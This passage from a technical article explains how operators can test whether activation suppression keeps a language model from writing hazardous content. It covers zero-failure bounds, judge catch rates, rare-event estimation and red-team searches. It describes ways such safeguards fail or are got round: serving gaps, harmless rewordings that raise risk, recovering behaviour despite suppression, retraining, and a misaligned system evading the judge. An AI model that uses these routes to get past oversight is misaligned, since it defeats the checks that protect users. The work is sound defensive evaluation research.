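Placing the probe before the edited layers avoids that last problem. In Qwen 3 32B, for example, the best activation cap started at layer 46, so a probe on earlier layers would read activations that the cap had not changed. But the probe would have fewer layers to read, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe missed more attacks when it read fewer layers.

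## What checks would show that a suppressed model produces nothing hazardous?

No finite number of tests can show that a suppressed model will never write anything hazardous. Tests can support a narrower claim, for example that the model gives harmful answers to one kind of request less often than a stated rate. The operator should write down that claim before testing, because the rest of the plan depends on it.

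For example, an operator might claim that Qwen 3 32B, with activation capping on layers 46 to 53 and its usual decoding settings, gives working instructions for a chemical weapon in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests about toxic chemicals from the service's current users. If the operator updates the model, moves the cap or opens the service to new users, the claim needs a new test.

The operator also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, because two judges could reasonably disagree about cases such as an answer from a circuit-breaker model that turns into nonsense partway through a recipe. The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. One insulting answer in 1,000 might be tolerable, but one set of weapon instructions in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 sets over a million requests.

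### Is the suppression active everywhere?

Before grading any text, the operator should confirm that the edit happens at every intended layer, position and step in the software that serves users, since a research copy may behave differently. Measuring the residual stream just after the edit is enough. Zeroing should leave a vector of length 0, projecting out a direction should leave almost nothing along it, and capping with a floor should leave no component below the floor.

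Serving software may use separate code to process the prompt and to generate the answer, so a cap on the residual stream may run during only one of these stages. Counting how many times the cap checks the stream can reveal this. The count should include checks that leave the stream unchanged, as most do. For a 200-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the model computes a residual stream at 299 positions, because it never reads the last token it generates. A cap on eight layers should therefore run 2,392 times. If it runs 1,600 times, it covers only the prompt, and if it runs 792 times, it covers only the answer.

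Cached keys and values need a separate check. Many services save them for common prompt openings, such as system prompts, and reuse them for many users. Any saved before suppression began are unsuppressed. The operator can run the same prompts before and after emptying the cache and compare the logits.

The operator should also list every model whose text can reach a user. The list may include a drafter or a fallback model that takes over when the main one is busy or when a safeguard blocks a request. If the suppression applies only to the main model, tests of that model don't cover the others.

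### Does the prompt still affect the output?

Full suppression allows a stronger test than partial suppression does. If the operator zeroes the residual stream at every position and step, and nothing bypasses the edit, the logits can't depend on the prompt. To test this, the operator runs pairs of different prompts, x and x′, and records the largest difference in any token's logit:

δ = max over tokens i of |z_i(x) − z_i(x′)|

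The prompts should differ in subject, language and length, because a leak might reveal only one of these. The operator should also repeat the comparison later in the answer, in case the edit stops after the first few tokens.

In a model without biases, every logit should be exactly 0, because multiplying and adding zeros involves no rounding. In a model with biases, attention averages identical vectors using weights that sum only approximately to 1, so the logits may differ slightly between prompts. Running the model at higher numerical precision helps identify the cause, because differences due to rounding shrink while those due to a real leak stay about the same size.

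The size of δ limits how much the prompt can change the probability of any text. At temperature T, for the same answer y of m tokens:

P(y | x) / P(y | x′) ≤ exp(2δm / T)

Suppose T is 1 and the answer has 1,000 tokens. If δ is 0.00001 at every step, changing the prompt can make that answer at most 2 per cent more likely. If δ is 0.01, the limit is a factor of about 500 million, so even a small difference in logits can matter over a long answer. Comparing only the generated text could miss such a difference, because two prompts can produce different logits but the same most probable token.

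Two controls show whether the test can detect a leak. With the suppression off, the logits should differ widely between prompts. They should also differ if the operator leaves one prompt position unedited.

Passing the test shows that the request doesn't influence the answer, but the answer could still be harmful. A fully zeroed model has the same token probabilities at every step, so the operator can check for harmful output by inspecting them once. If an edit removes the prompt but lets the model read its own answer, the model may still write coherent text that doesn't depend on the prompt, so the operator has to grade the text for harm.

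### Comparing answers with the suppression on and off

Under partial suppression the logits are supposed to depend on the prompt, so the operator has to examine complete answers. The operator first needs to confirm that the unsuppressed model gives harmful answers. If it gives only 2 in 500, there is about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in the next 500 even if suppression has no effect.

Checking one greedy answer per prompt may miss hazardous output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

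| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge, which was another language model. If a judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 per cent of requests at this number of samples. People should therefore check the flagged answers.

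Running the same prompts with and without suppression shows which harmful answers it stops. Cui and colleagues counted only cases where the original model showed the behaviour and the clamp stopped it. In their biology test, they kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which guards against a model scoring well by favouring one letter.

A safety test should also keep the prompts that the original model refused. Suppression can weaken refusal, so some of those prompts may now get harmful answers. If suppression stops 50 harmful answers and causes 20 new ones, the operator should report both numbers and not just the net reduction of 30.

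The test should include every language that the claim covers, because a cap set on English text can act differently in other languages. The operator also has to check which language the model answers in. Yoo and colleagues translated their jailbreak as well as the harmful requests because the model often answered in English when the prompt opened in English. They used a model's translations, which no person checked. In a safety test, a harmless answer to a request that lost its meaning in translation could be mistaken for successful suppression.

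Other tests should cover the formats and uses the service allows, such as code, tables, translation and long conversations. For tool calls, the judge has to see the command and its arguments, since the accompanying text may look harmless. The judge should read each answer to the end, because a model can start with a refusal or an unrelated subject and then return to the request. If users can change the decoding settings, the tests should include the most extreme values they can choose.

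A test that covers many conditions needs many samples. Twenty languages, five formats and three decoding settings make 300 combinations, so a test with 3,000 answers has ten for each. Even if none of those ten is harmful, the failure rate for that combination could be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A low overall rate therefore doesn't show that every language is safe.

Testing the model on harmless tasks shows whether the suppression is selective. This check is needed because a model that writes only nonsense passes every test for hazardous content. The tasks should include subjects close to the hazard, because an average over general tasks can hide damage in those subjects, such as RMU's effect on virology.

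### How many hazards does the judge miss?

The operator can measure the judge's catch rate by mixing answers that experts have confirmed as hazardous into the ones the judge grades. A judge that recognises a clear, complete recipe may miss the same recipe in broken sentences, so these samples should resemble what a suppressed model might write, including partial instructions, answers with errors and answers that turn into nonsense halfway.

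A judge's overall agreement with human graders is a poor substitute for its catch rate. If 20 of 200 answers are hazardous, a judge could miss 16 of them and still agree with the humans on 92 per cent of the sample. Overall agreement is least informative when hazardous answers are rare, which is also when misses matter most.

The judge's catch rate is an estimate. If the judge catches 80 of 100 known samples, its true catch rate on similar answers could be as low as about 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The rate may also vary between languages and subjects. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge misses, and a fixed set of samples wouldn't measure that.

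### What zero failures can show

Suppose the operator tests 3,000 independent requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent, or up to about 1,000 expected failures in a million similar requests. When n requests produce no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n.

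The 0.1 per cent bound assumes that the judge catches every hazard. If it catches only 80 per cent, that bound applies only to detected failures, and the bound on all failures is about 0.125 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.8). With the lower catch rate of 72 per cent, it is about 0.14 per cent. That last figure combines two estimates, each with 95 per cent confidence, so the overall confidence may be as low as 90 per cent.

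| Requests tested, with no failures found | Bound per million requests, perfect judge | Bound per million requests, judge that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 9,900 | about 12,400 |
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,250 |
| 30,000 | about 100 | about 125 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 | about 1.25 |

One confirmed failure in 3,000 prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1,600 per million, assuming a perfect judge. The operator can't fix the model's response to that prompt, drop the prompt from the results and still claim zero failures. A changed model needs a new test on new prompts.

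The requests also have to be independent. Sampling 30 answers to each of 100 prompts gives 3,000 answers, but they provide much less information about other prompts than 3,000 answers to different prompts would. If 2 per cent of prompts always produce hazardous output, a random set of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them. It is better to draw 3,000 separate requests from real traffic and generate one answer to each.

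Testing several settings and keeping the best can also make the bound misleading. Suppose 20 suppression settings all have a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and the operator tests each on 3,000 requests. Each setting has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one shows none. The operator should therefore choose the setting using one set of prompts and test it on another.

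### Users who search for failures

The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the test requests. A user searching for failures changes each request based on earlier answers, so their requests come from a different distribution. Prompts that cause failures may be very rare in ordinary traffic but still easy to find on purpose.

Ordinary rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to get around the safeguards. For one request, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 28 per cent chance for the riskiest rewording. The first figure is too low for their direct sampling to confirm, but sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers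 sooner.

A claim about users who deliberately seek hazardous output needs a separate test, in which skilled people try to make the suppressed model produce it. A report of the test should state how many attempts they made, how much time they had and what they knew about the suppression. If every attempt fails, the model withstood that effort, but the result doesn't give a failure rate for other attackers. A single successful prompt also doesn't show how often the model produces hazardous output in ordinary use.

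### Estimating failures too rare to observe

To show by direct sampling that a model fails less than once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million answers without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates with fewer samples.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how often an input from a known distribution leads to a specified output, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and English words. The rare output was a particular token receiving the highest logit.

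The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The tokens then selected had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

The first type of method, importance sampling, draws from a different distribution q in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of h(x) · p(x) / q(x), over samples x from q

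Here h(x) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and p is the original distribution. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.00001 under p and 0.1 under q. In 1,000 draws from q, it would occur about 100 times, with an average weight of 0.0001. Adding those weights and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, the probability under p.

The second type, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits and uses it to estimate the event's probability. The better of the two versions splits each final vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Recombining 65,536 vectors this way gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, so the estimate can be above zero even if no real input has produced the token.

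Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which an operator wouldn't have. They also point out that a single-token output is unrealistic, since a simple filter could block it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continued this work on the same kind of small model. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Such an estimate isn't evidence that a failure is impossible. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability of rare events because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

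The paper's own method divides a rare event into more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a billion. This method often did best when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The older extrapolation method could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily. For hazardous content, a method that tends to overestimate the probability may be safer.

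Later methods estimate the probability of rare answers to a fixed prompt, which is closer to what testing suppression requires. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the sampling distribution q. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. For a suppressed model, p would be the probability of the answer with the suppression on. The estimate may be too low if the unsafe version rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the suppressed model can write.

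Researchers have verified estimates of still rarer events in simpler settings. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then corrected the estimate for that change. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters.

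For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, the method needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. In 95 per cent of repeated runs, the estimate was typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the estimate were 1 in 100 million, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. That may be precise enough to set priorities, but it is a wide range for a safety guarantee.

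*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighted ensemble sampling for language models. The method samples only from the original model. It pauses partly written answers at set points, groups them by how likely they seem to become harmful, and shifts more of the samples to the groups that seem more likely to.

Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem to be heading towards harmful content. The software replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It reduces the other 98 to 50 answers that share a weight of 0.98. If five of the 50 copies end up harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of harmful output is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 per cent.

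Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software groups the answers. Suppression may distort the activations that their method can use to form these groups. Poor groups would make the method less efficient but wouldn't bias the estimate. A single run can still return zero if it finds no harmful answers.

### Forecasting from small tests

An operator may also want to know how the worst case changes as a service receives more requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities tend to grow with the number of queries in a predictable way:

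−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c · log n + d

One query in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher, and c and d are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of producing hazardous output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce hazardous output about once in 60 answers, although none of the first 1,000 queries did so more than once in 10,000 answers.

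Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72 per cent were that close. About a third of all the forecasts were too low.

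Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they missed the same content in other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords, and the forecasts were again fairly accurate. All the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's answers.

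The two approaches can be combined because a forecast needs a probability for each query. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. An operator would have to remeasure the probabilities with suppression on, because suppression could change how quickly the risk grows.

### Probes, recovery tests and retraining tests

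Probes can show that information about a hazard remains in the residual stream. The operator should fit new linear and nonlinear probes after adding the suppression, since probes fitted earlier may miss information that is now represented elsewhere. A negative result rules out only information that such probes could detect at the layer tested.

A positive result doesn't show that the model will write anything hazardous, because the model may use the information only to refuse, or not use it at all. It is a reason to test the model's answers on that subject more thoroughly, but it should not count as a failure in the harmful-answer rate.

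A recovery test checks whether a suppressed behaviour can return while the suppression stays on. If it can, the suppression target affects the behaviour, but the model can still produce the behaviour without it. Cui and colleagues, who could change the model's activations directly, recovered 90 of 91 suppressed biology answers and 95.8 per cent of the cases in a refusal test. Like their result on the name task, these figures don't predict how often suppression would fail for ordinary users.

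The biology result is also weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it may seem. The test changed the model's activations to make it output the correct letter out of four, and a strong enough change might produce that letter even in a model that didn't know the answer. One possible control is to target the wrong letters too. If they appear just as easily, the test shows only that changes to the activations can control the output.

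Finding a circuit, a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour, doesn't rule out other routes to that behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models, mainly for a sequence-copying task. Repeated searches on the same model found circuits with different connections that did the same work.

Some tests can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. A common method keeps every connection leaving the chosen components, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

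Retraining tests matter when users can train the model further. The operator trains a copy of the suppressed model on a fixed amount of data and checks whether the harmful answers return. Training on harmless data shows whether ordinary customisation undoes the suppression, and training on the hazardous subject shows how well it resists deliberate retraining.

A retraining test needs a comparison model that never learned the hazardous material, because both models may learn it from the new data. If the suppressed model recovers after 100 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000, much of the knowledge was probably still there. If they learn at the same speed, the test gives no sign of hidden knowledge. When a service allows neither retraining nor access to the weights, a fast recovery is evidence of what would happen if the weights leaked, but it is little evidence about the answers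 that current users receive.

### Which check supports which claim?

| Check | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the stream after each edit | The edit is active at every intended layer, position and step, in every model that serves users | The intended activations are suppressed |
| Compare logits across prompts | They agree within numerical error throughout the answer | The request does not influence the answer |
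| Run the same prompts with suppression on and off | The unsuppressed model gives harmful answers and the suppressed one gives far fewer | The suppression reduces harmful answers on these prompts |
| Test harmless tasks, including closely related ones | Scores and refusal rates stay about the same | The effect is selective and not a general breakdown |
| Give the judge known hazardous samples | It catches a measured share of them | The operator can correct the failure rate for similar missed hazards |
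| Grade n independent requests | No failures | The failure rate is below about 3/n, divided by the judge's catch rate, for similar requests (95% confidence) |
| Have skilled people search for failures | They find none in a stated number of attempts | The model withstood that amount and kind of effort |
| Estimate rare outputs | A low estimate from a method checked against known probabilities | Failures are probably rare for the tested prompts, within the method's error |
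| Forecast from a smaller test | The predicted worst case stays below the chosen limit | The risk is probably acceptable at a larger scale, if users and requests stay similar |
| Fit new probes | They cannot detect the hazard | No information that these probes can read was found at the tested layers |
| Try to recover the behaviour inside the model | It does not return | The tested changes found no other route to the behaviour |
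| Retrain a copy | Harmful answers do not return faster than in a comparison model | The suppression resists that amount and kind of training |
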